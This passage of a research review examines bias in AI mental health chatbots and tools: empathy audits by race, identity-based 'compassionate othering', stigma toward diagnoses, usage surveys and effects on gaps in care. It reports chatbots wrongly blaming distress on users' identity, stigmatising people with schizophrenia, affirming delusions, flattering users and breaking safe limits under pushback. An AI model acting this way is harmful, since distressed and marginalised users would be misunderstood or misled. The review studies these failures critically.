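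Newer models can therefore still be less accurate for some groups, at least with simple prompts. Reasoning may not remove the bias, since a difference can lose statistical significance without disappearing, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the prompts. Reasoning may also help less in psychiatric cases. A model can reason from a radiologist's concrete findings, but a psychiatric case consists largely of other people's descriptions of the patient. If those descriptions are biased, careful reasoning can still lead to a biased conclusion.

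Developers could run psychiatric audits before they release a model and publish the results in its system card, the report on a model's abilities and risks that accompanies its release. A general test of stereotypes would be a poor substitute, because a model can avoid saying anything offensive about a group and still omit medication from a Black patient's treatment plan or recommend an unnecessary psychiatric assessment for a gay patient. To detect these errors, a developer would need cases with independently established diagnoses and treatment needs, several ways of signalling identity, and enough repeated answers to measure how much the model's advice varies when nothing about the patient has changed.

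## How language models reply to people in distress

Even when a chatbot makes no diagnostic error, it can fail someone in distress by responding less warmly to some people than to others, leaving out a crisis line, or sounding kind while misunderstanding what is troubling them. The largest audit described here found that six models handled suicide risk about equally well regardless of the identity the writer disclosed, but some were much more likely to attribute distress to a minority identity than to a majority one. The evidence for an earlier finding, that GPT-4 replies to Black people with less empathy, is weaker than it first appears.

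### Empathy towards Black and Asian users

In *Can AI Relate*, Gabriel, Puri and colleagues (2024) collected 12,513 posts from 26 Reddit forums, most of them about mental health, and had a 2023 version of GPT-4 reply to some of them. The replies were fairly good overall. Two clinical psychologists rated replies to 50 posts without knowing who or what had written each reply. They gave GPT-4 an average of about 3.1 out of 5 for encouraging positive change, and Reddit users about 2.2.

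To compare groups, the team used small language models trained to detect three parts of empathy: warmth towards the writer, understanding of their experience, and interest in hearing more about it. The models score each part from 0 (absent) to 2 (strong), and the overall score is the average of the three. The team then ran two experiments, which gave quite different results.

The first was a counterfactual audit of 11 posts that contained no clue to the writer's race, age or gender. The researchers edited each post to present the writer as a Black or White man or woman, either explicitly ("I am a 32yo Black woman") or through a hint such as a mention of natural hair. They also paid crowd workers to answer the same posts as if writing to a friend. GPT-4's overall score varied less than theirs. It stayed between 0.47 and 0.55 across the eight versions, compared with 0.53 for the unaltered posts,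 while the crowd workers' scores ranged from 0.34 to 0.54. GPT-4's racial gap in warmth was tiny, with averages of 1.34 for Black writers and 1.36 for White writers. The crowd workers averaged 0.70 and 0.88.

The second experiment used real posts. The team used GPT-4 to guess each poster's race from the text, and it labelled 253 posts as Black, 58 as Asian, 47 as White and 520 as having no clear sign of race. GPT-4's replies to Black posters scored 2% to 15% lower on empathy than its replies to White posters or those of unknown race, depending on the prompt. Its replies to Asian posters scored 5% to 17% lower.

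Differences in the posts may explain part of these gaps. GPT-4 could label a poster as Black only if something in the post suggested it, and three of the forums were specifically for Black users. Some of these posts may have called for a different kind of reply. Someone who asks how to find a Black therapist, for example, may need a directory more than sympathy. Other Reddit users' replies to the same Black posters also scored lower, at 0.447 compared with 0.503 for White posters, a gap of 11%. GPT-4 and the Reddit users could share a bias, but the content of the posts could also have produced both gaps. Since GPT-4's gap almost vanished when the content was the same, differing content probably explains much of it. However, the first experiment added only a phrase to each post, so it would have missed any reaction to the way Black users write.

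The groups were also small and hard to define. Only 47 posters counted as White, and people who reveal that they are White while describing their distress may not be typical of White users. The first experiment provides no check on the result for Asian posters, because it included only Black and White identities. One researcher reviewed GPT-4's guesses on 100 random posts and agreed with 94% of the guesses about race, but many of the matches may be posts that both labelled "unknown". Another method, which infers race from dialect, classified none of the 145 posts from a forum for Black women as written by a Black person.

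The empathy score is another source of uncertainty. Overall scores were around 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 2, so a 15% drop is less than 0.1 points, and nobody tested whether a reader would notice it. Gabriel and colleagues checked the scoring models' accuracy overall but not by group. If those models fail to recognise some styles of support, a difference in style could show up as a gap in empathy.

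The team also tried two instructions for reducing the gap. When they told GPT-4 not to use race, gender or age, it still scored significantly lower for Black posters. When they told it to take these into account, they found no significant racial difference. None of the other four prompts had that result, but the groups were too small for it to establish that the replies were equally good. GPT-3.5, however, still showed significant gaps under both instructions, and Mental-LLaMA, a smaller model trained on mental health data, did better when told to ignore demographics.

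### Equal safety, different explanations

In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) worked on a much larger scale and avoided the problem of differing content. They used 1,307 English social media posts that mentioned none of the identities they wanted to test. In 1,154 of these, the writer expressed suicidal thoughts or behaviour, and in the other 153 the writer was lonely or felt unloved but showed no sign of suicidal thinking.

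Each post appeared in 16 versions. One was unchanged, and the others opened with a short sentence such as "I'm Muslim." Nine of the added identities were marginalised (gay, lesbian, bisexual, trans, Black, Latino, Muslim, disabled and immigrant) and four were majority identities (straight, cisgender, White and Christian). The last two, student and teacher, tested the effect of revealing any personal detail. Six models answered every version: Gemini-3.8-Flash, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4-mini and MedGemma-1.5-4B, a small medical model. The basic prompt was an instruction to be helpful and empathetic.

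The safety of replies hardly depended on the writer's identity. The team counted a reply as a refusal if it declined to help, only referred the writer elsewhere, or offered generic reassurance. In all but one comparison, refusal rates for marginalised and majority identities were within two percentage points of each other, and no model refused marginalised writers meaningfully more often. Each model's rates of recognising suicide risk and giving a crisis resource also differed by less than two points across identities. The choice of model mattered far more. Phi-4-mini recognised the risk in about half of its replies, and Gemini did so in at least 96%.

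The models differed more in how they explained the distress. The team used GPT-5-nano as an LLM judge to flag replies that presumed or suggested the writer's identity was a cause of their distress when the post had not said so. On the suicidal posts from Reddit, the judge flagged 4.6% of Gemini's replies to marginalised writers and 0.5% of its replies to majority writers. On a second set of self-harm posts, the figures were 8.7% and 0.3%. Qwen's results were almost identical to Gemini's. GPT-4o-mini, Llama and MedGemma showed smaller gaps in the same direction, and Phi-4-mini's replies were hardly ever flagged.

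The table shows results for some of the identities, averaged over all six models. "Blamed" is the share of replies that attributed the distress to the identity, and "resource" is the share that offered help specific to that identity, such as a helpline for transgender people.

| Identity added | Suicidal Reddit posts: blamed | Suicidal Reddit posts: resource | Other distress: blamed | Other distress: resource |
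|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrant | 5.1% | 0.8% | 14.3% | 4.0% |
| Trans | 3.5% | 19.0% | 8.6% | 13.5% |
| Black | 2.1% | 8.3% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Gay | 1.6% | 18.9% | 4.5% | 12.1% |
| Disabled | 1.4% | 0.7% | 7.0% | 2.3% |
| Muslim | 0.3% | 8.7% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| White | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Teacher | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 0.8% |

Immigrants fared worst. Gemini linked their distress to being an immigrant in 14% of its replies to the suicidal Reddit posts and 34% of its replies to the self-harm posts. Yet immigrants were among the least likely to get help specific to their situation. The models linked distress to identity more often when the writer was not suicidal, perhaps because replies to suicidal people focus on immediate safety and have less room for explanations.

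In one of the paired examples, the writer had lied to a therapist about suicidal thoughts, was struggling not to self-harm after surgery, and was worried about rent and a relationship. When the post opened with "I'm White", the model acknowledged the surgery, the depression, the relationship and the writer's "financial worries". When it opened with "I'm an immigrant", the model wrote nearly the same sentence but replaced the financial worries with "your immigration status".

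The second reply overlooks a problem the writer described and adds one they never mentioned. It also hints at legal trouble, although many immigrants are citizens or permanent residents. If the conversation continued this way, the writer might get advice about visas but none about paying the rent. A check for refusals or missing crisis hotline numbers would not detect the mistake, and the sentence sounds as sympathetic as the one it replaced.

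People seldom open a message with a fact they think is irrelevant, so a human reader might also take "I'm an immigrant" at the start of a stranger's letter about despair as a clue to its cause. This does not fully explain the models' replies, because they rarely attributed distress to the comparison identities of being White or being a teacher, even though teaching can be very stressful. The models had apparently learned that some identities are more likely than others to explain suffering, which may be true on average but wrong about the person writing.

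The small gaps are less certain than the large ones. A member of the team checked 50 of the judge's labels and agreed with 49, but the judge also flagged 1.7% of Gemini's replies to suicidal Reddit posts with no added identity. Errors of that size could explain part of the gap in models that rarely blamed identity, but not a rate of 34%.

#### The clinician-written instructions

Goel and colleagues repeated the test with a longer prompt developed with clinicians. It told the model to judge silently whether the writer was in crisis, at elevated risk or neither, then follow steps for that level. The share of replies to marginalised writers that blamed their identity fell from 1.9% to 0.3% on the suicidal Reddit posts and from 3.6% to 0.8% on the self-harm posts. With the longer prompt, models gave crisis resources in 93% to 100% of replies. Between 1% and 5% of replies had at least one fault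 on a 29-item list of risks, compared with 11% to 15% of Gemini's replies and 48% to 61% of MedGemma's under the basic prompt.

The prompt did not mention identity. It probably worked mainly by limiting crisis replies to about 150 words and prohibiting general advice, which left little room for explanations. The models therefore also mentioned identity less in other ways, which could mean fewer referrals to services that a gay or transgender person might have wanted. The improvement was uneven. Qwen still blamed disability in 2.8% of its replies to disabled writers of suicidal Reddit posts, down from 3.4%, and MedGemma's rate rose from 1.4% to 1.8%.

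A short, scripted reply makes sense when someone may be about to hurt themselves. It is less suitable for the many conversations in which nobody is in danger and the person wants to talk about why they feel bad. The models also attributed distress to the person's identity most often in those conversations.

### Replies to LGBTQIA+ users

A smaller study of ChatGPT, *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (Callihoo, Singh and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern in those everyday conversations. The researchers took 50 questions that people had sent to an online counselling site about depression, anxiety, self-esteem or the end of a relationship. They asked ChatGPT 5.3 each question in its original form, with a statement that the person was straight, and with a statement that the person was gay, lesbian, bisexual, queer or transgender. They asked each version three times, in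 separate chats, using the ordinary app in March 2026.

ChatGPT never refused to answer, and its practical advice was much the same in all three versions. But it mentioned the person's identity in reply to 39 of the 50 LGBTQIA+ versions and only two of the 50 straight ones. The researchers judged that it focused on identity more than the question required in nine LGBTQIA+ cases and no straight ones. For example, one man asked why he could no longer laugh. In the version where he said he was gay, ChatGPT suggested that he might carry "subtle social pressure" or past rejection, and that he might have used humour to protect himself. He had mentioned none of this, and ChatGPT did not suggest it in reply to the other two versions.

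The researchers also found discriminatory treatment in two LGBTQIA+ cases. In one, ChatGPT warned a man who was depressed because of chronic pain not to isolate himself, "especially as a gay man". A difference of two cases to none could easily be due to chance, but nine to none is unlikely to be. However, the coders could see which identity each question contained, and they had to judge how much attention to identity was "unnecessary".

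These counts can also overstate how common the behaviour was, because a case counted if any of its three replies showed it. Nine cases could mean 9 to 27 of the 150 replies, or 6% to 18%. The lower figure is close to the rates that Goel and colleagues found for gay and transgender people whose posts were not suicidal. The two teams measured slightly different things, but it is somewhat reassuring that a consumer app and a set of smaller models gave broadly similar results.

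ChatGPT also made an error in reply to a question with no added identity. A woman asked whether the voices in her head would ever stop and whether her medication could be causing them. ChatGPT replied as if she were worried about being bisexual. Callihoo and colleagues treat this as an invented identity. It could also be a fault in the experiment, because ChatGPT's memory feature can carry details from one chat to another, and the team used the default settings without reporting whether memory was off. If details from earlier prompts did carry over, they could have affected some of the other results too.

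#### What users said they wanted

Interviews with users suggest that saying too little about identity can also be a problem. Ma, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Experience of LGBTQ+ People Using Large Language Model Based Chatbots*, interviewed 18 LGBTQ+ and 13 other Americans who used chatbots at least weekly. Many of the LGBTQ+ users valued chatbots as a private place to say things they could not say to family or friends. One participant's friends had called being gay a mental problem, and the chatbot replied that there was nothing wrong with the participant. Another rehearsed coming out to her brother, with the chatbot playing him. Her brother reacted as well as the chatbot had, but she thought afterwards that relying on the rehearsal had been risky. Ten LGBTQ+ participants had practised social situations this way, and none of the straight participants had.

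Their main complaint was that the replies were too generic. Fifteen of the 18 LGBTQ+ participants were unhappy with how little the chatbot adapted to them, compared with five of the 13 others. When one man said that colleagues picked on him for being gay and had stopped inviting him to lunch, the chatbot told him to quit his job and improve himself. That advice ignored whether he could afford to leave, and it treated other people's prejudice as his fault.

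These interviews are consistent with the audits, in which the models brought up identity too often, because the cases differ in who linked the problem to identity. The man at work had said that he was being mistreated for being gay, and the chatbot failed to deal with it. The man who could no longer laugh had not connected this to being gay, but ChatGPT did. In both cases, a better reply would have started from what the person had said.

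The interviews cannot show how common either failure is. Ma and colleagues recruited regular users through Reddit forums about chatbots, so the sample leaves out people who stopped after a bad experience. Only one participant identified as transgender. They also asked only the LGBTQ+ participants about identity, which makes the two groups' answers hard to compare. The participants used chatbots from 2023 or earlier. ChatGPT 5.3 readily discusses identity, which suggests that newer systems may now err in the opposite direction.

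### The case for naming minority stress

Some explanations that these audits count as unsupported might be good care. According to minority stress theory, stigma and discrimination put strain on members of marginalised groups on top of the difficulties that anyone can have, and there is good evidence for this across populations. A person may not have connected their distress to stigma or discrimination, or may be testing whether it is safe to raise the subject. Someone who has spent years blaming themselves for feeling like an outsider could be relieved to hear that other people's hostility may be part of the reason. A chatbot that never mentioned this possibility would treat racism or homophobia as irrelevant to mental health.

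Goel and colleagues accept the theory but object to applying it to an individual without evidence. They call the result "compassionate othering", a term from research on how medical students write about refugee patients. The reply is sympathetic but treats the person mainly as a member of a suffering group, and the group's story replaces their own. Goel and colleagues argue that this could also damage trust. A suicidal person who feels misunderstood may leave the conversation before reaching the crisis line.

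The objection is strongest when the model replaces something the person said, as when it substituted immigration status for rent. No general fact about immigrants could justify that. The objection is weaker when the model only adds a possibility to the person's own account. The judge in this audit flagged replies that "suggested" a link as well as those that presumed one, so some flagged replies may have been tentative enough to be helpful.

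A model also cannot tell from a group average which people it applies to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that discrimination contributes to the distress of 40 out of 100 immigrants who write to a chatbot. A model that tells all of them discrimination is contributing will be wrong about 60, while never mentioning it would overlook the other 40. If the model asks, "Has the way people treat you here been part of this?", it can raise the subject with the 40 without telling the other 60 something false. Clinicians trained in culturally informed care already ask patients for their own explanation of what is wrong before offering one. Even a question can be tiresome for someone who gets it every time they mention their background, so the model should ask it after responding to what they wrote about.

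The results also make it hard to defend the models' behaviour as good care. The models blamed distress on identity most often for immigrants, yet offered them almost no specific resources. If they mentioned identity in order to help, one would expect immigrants to get the most relevant support. Part of the reason for the lack of resources may be that the US has well-known helplines for LGBTQ+ people but no equally famous one for immigrants. Even so, attributing someone's distress to their identity is of little use to them if no help comes with it.

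This dispute also affects how to interpret empathy scores. Gabriel and colleagues gave replies credit for "interpretation", or showing an understanding of what the writer is going through. A reply that tells a lonely Black woman that people always expect Black women to be strong could earn that credit even if it is wrong about her. As Goel and colleagues point out, higher empathy scores for minority users may therefore partly reflect more assumptions about them. Telling GPT-4 to take demographics into account seemed to remove its racial gap, but it could have done so by prompting such assumptions. Gabriel and colleagues did not check for unsupported explanations, so their results cannot show whether this happened.

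*Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (2025) compared four families of models across users' culture, age and gender. Replies to a woman from a Confucian culture drew more on that culture, while replies to a man from an English-speaking culture focused on solving the problem. Either style could suit some people, but a woman who wanted practical advice and got remarks about family duty would have reason to complain, even if the model scored equally well on empathy for both users.

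None of these studies asked people from the groups concerned to rate the replies that blamed identity, so it is unknown how often such replies would make users feel understood or stereotyped.

### Stigma towards people with a diagnosis

People with serious mental illnesses are themselves a minority group with little social power, and language models' replies can be prejudiced against them. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) adapted a test from a long-running American survey. They gave GPT-4o and four Llama models short descriptions of a person with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or only the ordinary troubles of daily life. They then asked, for example, whether the model would be willing to work closely with the person and how likely the person was to be violent. They included guidance from therapists' manuals in the prompt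 to get the best answers the models could give.

GPT-4o gave the stigmatising answer 38% of the time on average, and the largest Llama model gave it 75% of the time. All but the smallest model gave significantly more negative answers about schizophrenia and alcohol dependence than about depression, and none of them gave stigmatising answers about the person with ordinary troubles. Every model always answered that it would be unwilling to have the person with alcohol dependence marry into the family. The largest Llama model almost always answered that the person with schizophrenia was likely to be violent. Larger models did not clearly do better than smaller ones.

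Some of these questions, such as the one about marrying into the family, do not literally apply to a language model. Its answers may be predictions of what people would say in a survey, and Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the answers may not match how a model behaves in other situations. The question about violence is more informative because the answer is a judgement about the person described, and a chatbot that rates someone who hears voices as likely to be violent might well treat that person as a threat.

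The team also tested how models replied to ten messages that showed signs of suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, mania or obsessive-compulsive disorder. GPT-4o and the newer Llama models replied appropriately less than 80% of the time, compared with 93% for 16 human therapists. The models did worst with delusions, which GPT-4o and the largest Llama model handled appropriately only about 45% of the time. When a user claimed to be dead, none of the models replied that the user was alive. A chatbot can therefore be unsafe for people with psychosis even if it is safe for most users.

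Clinicians diagnose schizophrenia more often in Black than in White Americans. A chatbot that treats everyone with that diagnosis as dangerous can therefore harm a larger share of its Black users than of its White users, even if it ignores race.

#### A retest with newer models

Sankar, Nafar and colleagues (2026) at BetterHelp, a company that sells online therapy, repeated and extended the test in *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma*. They tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, and added eating disorders, bipolar disorder, borderline personality disorder and psychosis. They report that neither their results nor earlier ones depended on the race or gender of the person described.

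The more capable Claude models gave fewer stigmatising final answers. When the team asked each model to explain its answer, the explanations contained much more stigma than the answers, and the more capable models' explanations were no better. One model was willing to accept a woman with depression into the family because her illness was treatable, which implies that it might reject someone whose illness was not. Telling a model to act as a therapist made its final answers less stigmatising but its explanations more so. In that role, models tended to interpret ordinary worries and poor sleep as symptoms of an illness.

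The finding on explanations needs some caution. The team counted even mild stigma, although under a stricter threshold most models' explanations still contained more stigma than their answers. Claude Opus 4.5 labelled the explanations and was also one of the models tested, showing notably few faults on ordinary troubles and borderline personality disorder. Its labels matched human ones closely on a sample of 100, but a model may rate reasoning like its own too favourably. BetterHelp also has a commercial interest in the shortcomings of chatbots that could compete with its therapists. Users may never see this kind of reasoning, either. Sankar and colleagues think it is likely to appear in open conversation, but they did not test that.

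### Longer conversations and newer models

The audits by Gabriel, Goel and Callihoo and their colleagues all examined single replies to single messages. Of the studies above, only the interviews involved people using a chatbot for their own distress, and none followed minority and majority users over time to see who got better. The newest models in these comparisons, Gemini-3.8-Flash and ChatGPT 5.3, are not the strongest now available, so these studies cannot establish whether the best current models make the same assumptions.

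Larger tests of longer conversations use simulated users. *VERA-MH* (2026) tests chatbots with 100 invented people at different levels of suicide risk, who vary in age, gender and financial stress. Its designers left out race because the language model playing the user might act out a stereotype. This precaution is sensible, but it means the test cannot detect whether a chatbot treats Black users worse. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) found that newer chatbots were generally safer in simulated mental health conversations. According to the paper, however, such conversations are unlikely to capture how culture, language and education shape the way people express symptoms, so the improvement may not be the same for everyone.

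Some failures appear only when a conversation continues. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) ran 32,555 simulated conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots, with small changes in how the teenager responded. In more than 80% of the chatbots, the rate of failure to keep to safe limits on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points when the teenager pushed back on an answer.

When a chatbot wrongly blames a user's distress on who they are, the user has to correct it. A gay man who replies that his low mood has nothing to do with being gay might get an apology and a better answer, in which case the first mistake does him little harm. The chatbot might instead return to the same explanation a few messages later, or treat his denial as a sign of shame. Researchers could test how chatbots respond by adding such a correction to the posts that Goel and colleagues used and continuing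 each conversation for another ten or twenty messages.

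## How deployment can widen or narrow gaps in care

A biased tool can still narrow a gap in care if it reaches enough people who would otherwise get no help, and an unbiased tool can widen one if it mostly reaches people who already have good care. In the United States, Black and Hispanic adults use AI for their mental health more than White adults do. There is much less evidence on whether this use leaves them better off, because the main deployment studies count users or referrals rather than how many people recover.

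### Reach multiplied by benefit

A group's average gain from a tool is the share of its members who use it multiplied by the average benefit per user. In an invented example, a chatbot lowers users' depression questionnaire scores by 4 points in group A and 3 points in group B, perhaps because it misunderstands some of what people in group B write. If 20% of group A use it, the group's average score falls by 0.8 points. Group B's average falls by 0.9 points if 30% use it, but by only 0.6 if 20% do.

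In the table, we assume group B's average score started 2 points worse than group A's. We also include a second chatbot that helps users in both groups equally.

| Tool and use | Gain in group A | Gain in group B | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased, used by 20% of A and 30% of B | 20% × 4 = 0.8 | 30% × 3 = 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Biased, used by 20% of each | 20% × 4 = 0.8 | 20% × 3 = 0.6 | 2.2 |
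| Unbiased, used by 20% of A and 10% of B | 20% × 4 = 0.8 | 10% × 4 = 0.4 | 2.4 |

The unbiased chatbot widens the gap the most because so few people in group B use it. The first chatbot's bias still matters. If that chatbot had helped group B's users by 4 points, 30% use would have cut the gap to 1.6 points.

The benefit per user depends on what the person would have done without the tool. Suppose one in 20 of group B's users gives up therapy that would have lowered their score by 8 points. Those users end up 5 points worse off, and group B's average gain at 30% use falls from 0.9 to 0.78, slightly less than group A's. Many small improvements can also offset a suicide in an average, so researchers need to count severe harms separately.

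### Who uses AI for mental health

KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March 2026 and found that 16% had sought mental health information or advice from an AI tool in the past year. The rate was 28% among adults under 30, 18% among those aged 30 to 49, and 8% among those 50 and over. It was 30% among uninsured adults and 14% among insured adults. Younger and Hispanic adults are more likely to be uninsured, and KFF's percentages do not separate the effects of age, race and insurance.

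In the same poll, use of AI for physical health did not differ by race or insurance status. General enthusiasm for AI is therefore unlikely to explain why Black, Hispanic and uninsured adults use it more for mental health.

Chatbot use and approval do not closely match. In *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, a Pew Research Center survey from June 2026, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) asked 3,488 adults whether chatbots do more to help or hurt people who use them for support with depression. The table compares the results with KFF's figures on use.

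| Group | Used AI for mental health in the past year | Think chatbots mostly help with depression | Think they mostly hurt | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 12% | 14% | 39% | 34% |
| Hispanic | 19% | 22% | 31% | 32% |
| Black | 21% | 16% | 25% | 40% |
| Asian | Not reported | 30% | 26% | 27% |

In the Pew survey, Black adults were less likely than White adults to think chatbots do harm, but hardly more likely to think they help. The figures for Asian adults cover only English speakers. Most respondents were judging other people's use. Adults under 30, the age group that uses AI most for mental health, were also the most pessimistic, with 41% thinking chatbots mostly hurt people with depression and 23% thinking they mostly help.

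People who have used AI for their mental health are much more positive. In KFF's poll, 85% were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers, though only 27% were very satisfied. KFF interviewed 234 of these users, too few for a precise comparison by race.

Income seems to affect why people use AI for health more than whether they do. In May 2026, a larger poll by KFF (2026) found that about three in ten adults across income groups used AI at least monthly for health information of any kind. But among people in the earlier poll who had used AI for physical or mental health, 32% of those with household incomes below $40,000 gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, compared with 19% overall.

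#### Young people

The evidence on race is weaker for young people. McBain, Bozick and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,058 people aged 12 to 21 in February and March 2025 for *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*. They found that 13.1% had asked AI for advice or help when feeling sad, angry or nervous, and 92.7% of these users found the advice somewhat or very helpful. Black users' odds of finding it helpful were 0.15 times those of White users, after adjustment for age, sex, region and family background.

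That ratio makes the gap sound larger than it is. If 95% of White users found the advice helpful, the ratio would correspond to 74% of Black users, and its confidence interval (0.04 to 0.65) would correspond to anything from 43% to 93%. The sample had 103 Black respondents, and at the overall rate of use, only about 13 of them would have used AI for this purpose.

The team repeated the survey in November 2025. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that use had risen to 19.2%, about the same as the share who had received professional counselling. Some of the rise may come from the wording, because the new question also covered feeling stressed. The growth was mainly in occasional use. The share of users who sought advice at least monthly fell from 65.5% to 42.8%, so these users made up about 8.6% of all young people in the first survey and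 8.2% in the second.

Black users in the second survey had 5.45 times the odds of White users of seeking advice at least monthly (confidence interval 1.44 to 20.66). Odds ratios exaggerate differences in likelihood when a behaviour is common. If 35% of White users sought advice at least monthly, a ratio of 5.45 would mean that 75% of Black users did, about twice the share. AJMC's *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (2026) nevertheless describes Black users as more than five times as likely to seek advice that often.

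Black young people may therefore use chatbots more often but find them less helpful, as one might expect of people with fewer alternatives. The numbers are too small to be confident of either claim. User ratings are also a poor measure of quality because chatbots tend to flatter people, as RAND notes.

#### The December 2026 report on Black Americans

In *Black adults turn to AI for mental health despite doubts* (*The Washington Informer*, December 3), Gore (2026) writes that Black Americans use AI for mental health because of gaps in access, but fear racial bias in the technology. The article's tags name KFF and the journal *npj Digital Medicine*. The claim about use probably comes from KFF's February and March poll, which found rates of use of 21% among Black adults and 12% among White adults.

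The poll gives less support to the claim about access. KFF broke down people's reasons for using AI by age and income but not by race. Its May poll did report reasons by race for social media: 23% of Black users and 12% of White users said that lacking a regular or affordable provider was a major reason they looked for health information there. The same could easily be true of AI, but that is an inference. KFF's published results include no question about racial bias, so the claim about fear must rest on other research, perhaps the work in *npj Digital Medicine*.

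### Access and trust

Fear of bias can make people more or less willing to use a digital tool. *Designing Digital Mental Health Tools to Support the Needs of Black Adults* reports on discussions and interviews in which Black adults felt they had few chances to talk about their mental health, partly because they worried about racial bias. They were open to an automated text messaging programme that would let them work on their problems alone, and wanted Black people to write its content. *Online Racism, Digital Mental Health Tools, and Online Mental Health Communication*, a survey of 1,005 Black young adults, found that those exposed to more racism online used digital mental health tools more. The survey took place at one point in time, so it cannot show that racism led them to use the tools.

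The NAACP, a US civil rights organisation, warns that AI could widen health gaps for Black Americans without better broadband, training and trust, according to San Bernardino American News' *NAACP Warns AI Could Worsen Black Health Disparities* (2026). *Digital Mental Health Through an Intersectional Lens* identifies language as another barrier, because many digital mental health tools exist only in English. The review also reports that people using the Spanish version of Wysa logged more sessions and disclosed more distress than those using the English version. The Spanish-version users may have been more distressed to begin with or had fewer places to turn, but either explanation suggests that an English-only app would have missed people with a real need.

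### The same advice in different circumstances

A tool that works well for the people its makers tested it on may work less well for others. It may be less accurate. For example, the phone model Adler and colleagues studied treated regular movement as a good sign in people for whom it was not. Even accurate advice can lose its value when people's circumstances change.

Suppose a company tests a chatbot on insured adults who have a doctor. When a user describes severe depression, the chatbot recommends asking the doctor about medication within the week, and many users do. The company then releases the chatbot to everyone. An uninsured user with the same symptoms gets the same reply but has no doctor to ask. A counterfactual audit would find no bias because the replies are identical, although the reply is much less useful to the uninsured user. This concern is realistic because uninsured adults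 in KFF's poll were about twice as likely as insured adults to use AI for mental health.

### Extra help or a substitute

Whether a chatbot adds to human care or replaces it may matter more than modest differences in the quality of its replies. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) collected written accounts from 53 US adults who had turned to AI during a mental health crisis. Many did so because they could not reach a professional or were afraid of burdening someone. For them, the realistic alternative was often coping alone. The sample was small, self-selected and mostly White, so it provides little evidence of how common this is in minority groups.

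Other evidence suggests that many people use chatbots alongside human care. In RAND's second survey, young people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health had 1.89 times the odds of using a chatbot for advice compared with those who had not. In KFF's poll, 42% of adults who had used AI for their mental health later followed up with a professional. The poll does not show how many of the rest needed professional care, or would have sought it if AI had not existed.

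Some people also appear to be using AI in place of some professional care. Maxwell School's *AI is changing how people seek mental health support* reports that, among people who had previously seen a counsellor, 28% relied less on human professionals after they began using AI for mental health. Some may have needed less help by then. The figure appears to come from the survey in *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, in which 35% of 1,805 US adults aged 18 to 49 used AI for mental health support at least weekly. KFF found much lower use, with only 28% of adults under 30 and 18% of those aged 30 to 49 having used it in the past year. The 35% figure comes from a commercial online panel, whose members may be unusually heavy users of technology, so the share who relied less on professionals may not be typical either.

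People can choose to replace a therapist with a chatbot, but an institution can also make the choice for them. If an insurer offered therapists to patients on its expensive plans and a chatbot to those on its cheap ones, it would create a two-tier system even if the chatbot treated every user equally well. Minority patients would be overrepresented in the lower tier wherever they are poorer on average.

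Wellesley Institute's *AI for mental health*, an opinion piece from a Canadian research institute, argues that groups who already struggle to get care are now getting worse services, based on too little evidence, and handing their health information to companies. It supports this partly with research on AI-generated psychiatric treatment plans, which it interprets as showing that models recommend worse care for racialised patients. If this refers to the study by Bouguettaya and colleagues, the claim is too strong, because that study had no White patients to compare them with.

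Chatbots can contribute to a two-tier system in which some areas have therapists and others rely on chatbots. A mediocre chatbot can help someone who has no chance of an appointment this year. But if the health service uses the chatbot to justify cutting therapists in that person's area, appointments there will become even harder to get. Surveys of individual users cannot detect this effect because it results from budget decisions.

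### What clinicians do with the advice

When a tool advises a clinician, its effect on patients depends on whether the clinician follows it. Suppose clinicians working alone recognise depression in 70 of every 100 depressed patients in both group A and group B, and a new tool detects it in 80 of every 100 in group A and 50 in group B. If the clinicians always follow the tool, they will recognise depression in 10 more of every 100 depressed patients in group A and 20 fewer in group B.

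The same tool could help both groups if clinicians used it as a second opinion and followed up anyone they or the tool identified. If the tool's misses were unrelated to the clinicians', together they would find 94 patients in group A and 85 in group B. Group B would be much better off than before, even though a gap would open where there was none. Someone who cares about untreated depression would probably accept this result and try to improve the tool, though someone who cares only about equality would reject it. Real gains would be smaller because a model trained on clinicians' records tends to miss the same patients they do. Following up more people would also lead to more false alarms.

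Clinicians can also add bias to fair advice. Suppose a tool correctly flags 80 depressed patients in each group, but clinicians dismiss 5% of the flags in group A and 25% of those in group B because they find the symptoms less convincing. Then 76 patients in group A and 60 in group B get help, and an audit of the tool alone would not detect this gap. Kugelmass's telephone experiment showed that therapists' decisions can depend on a caller's race, but it involved no AI advice, so it does not measure how often clinicians selectively override a tool.

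### When decisions become training data

Label bias can grow when clinicians examine only the people a tool flags. Suppose two equally large groups each include 100 depressed people, and the tool flags 80 of them in group A and 60 in group B. A model trained on the resulting records would tend to give people in group B lower scores, so it might flag only 50 of the depressed people in that group.

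Feedback can also work in the other direction. Suppose a suicide prevention programme mainly calls people in group A, and the calls prevent some attempts. The later records would contain fewer attempts in group A, so a new model trained on them might underestimate the risk its members would face without the calls. The programme could then move the calls to group B and leave group A with too little help. The size of the distortion depends on how many attempts the programme prevents. It would probably be small for REACH VET, which reduced documented attempts among flagged veterans by about 5%.

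### A referral chatbot in England

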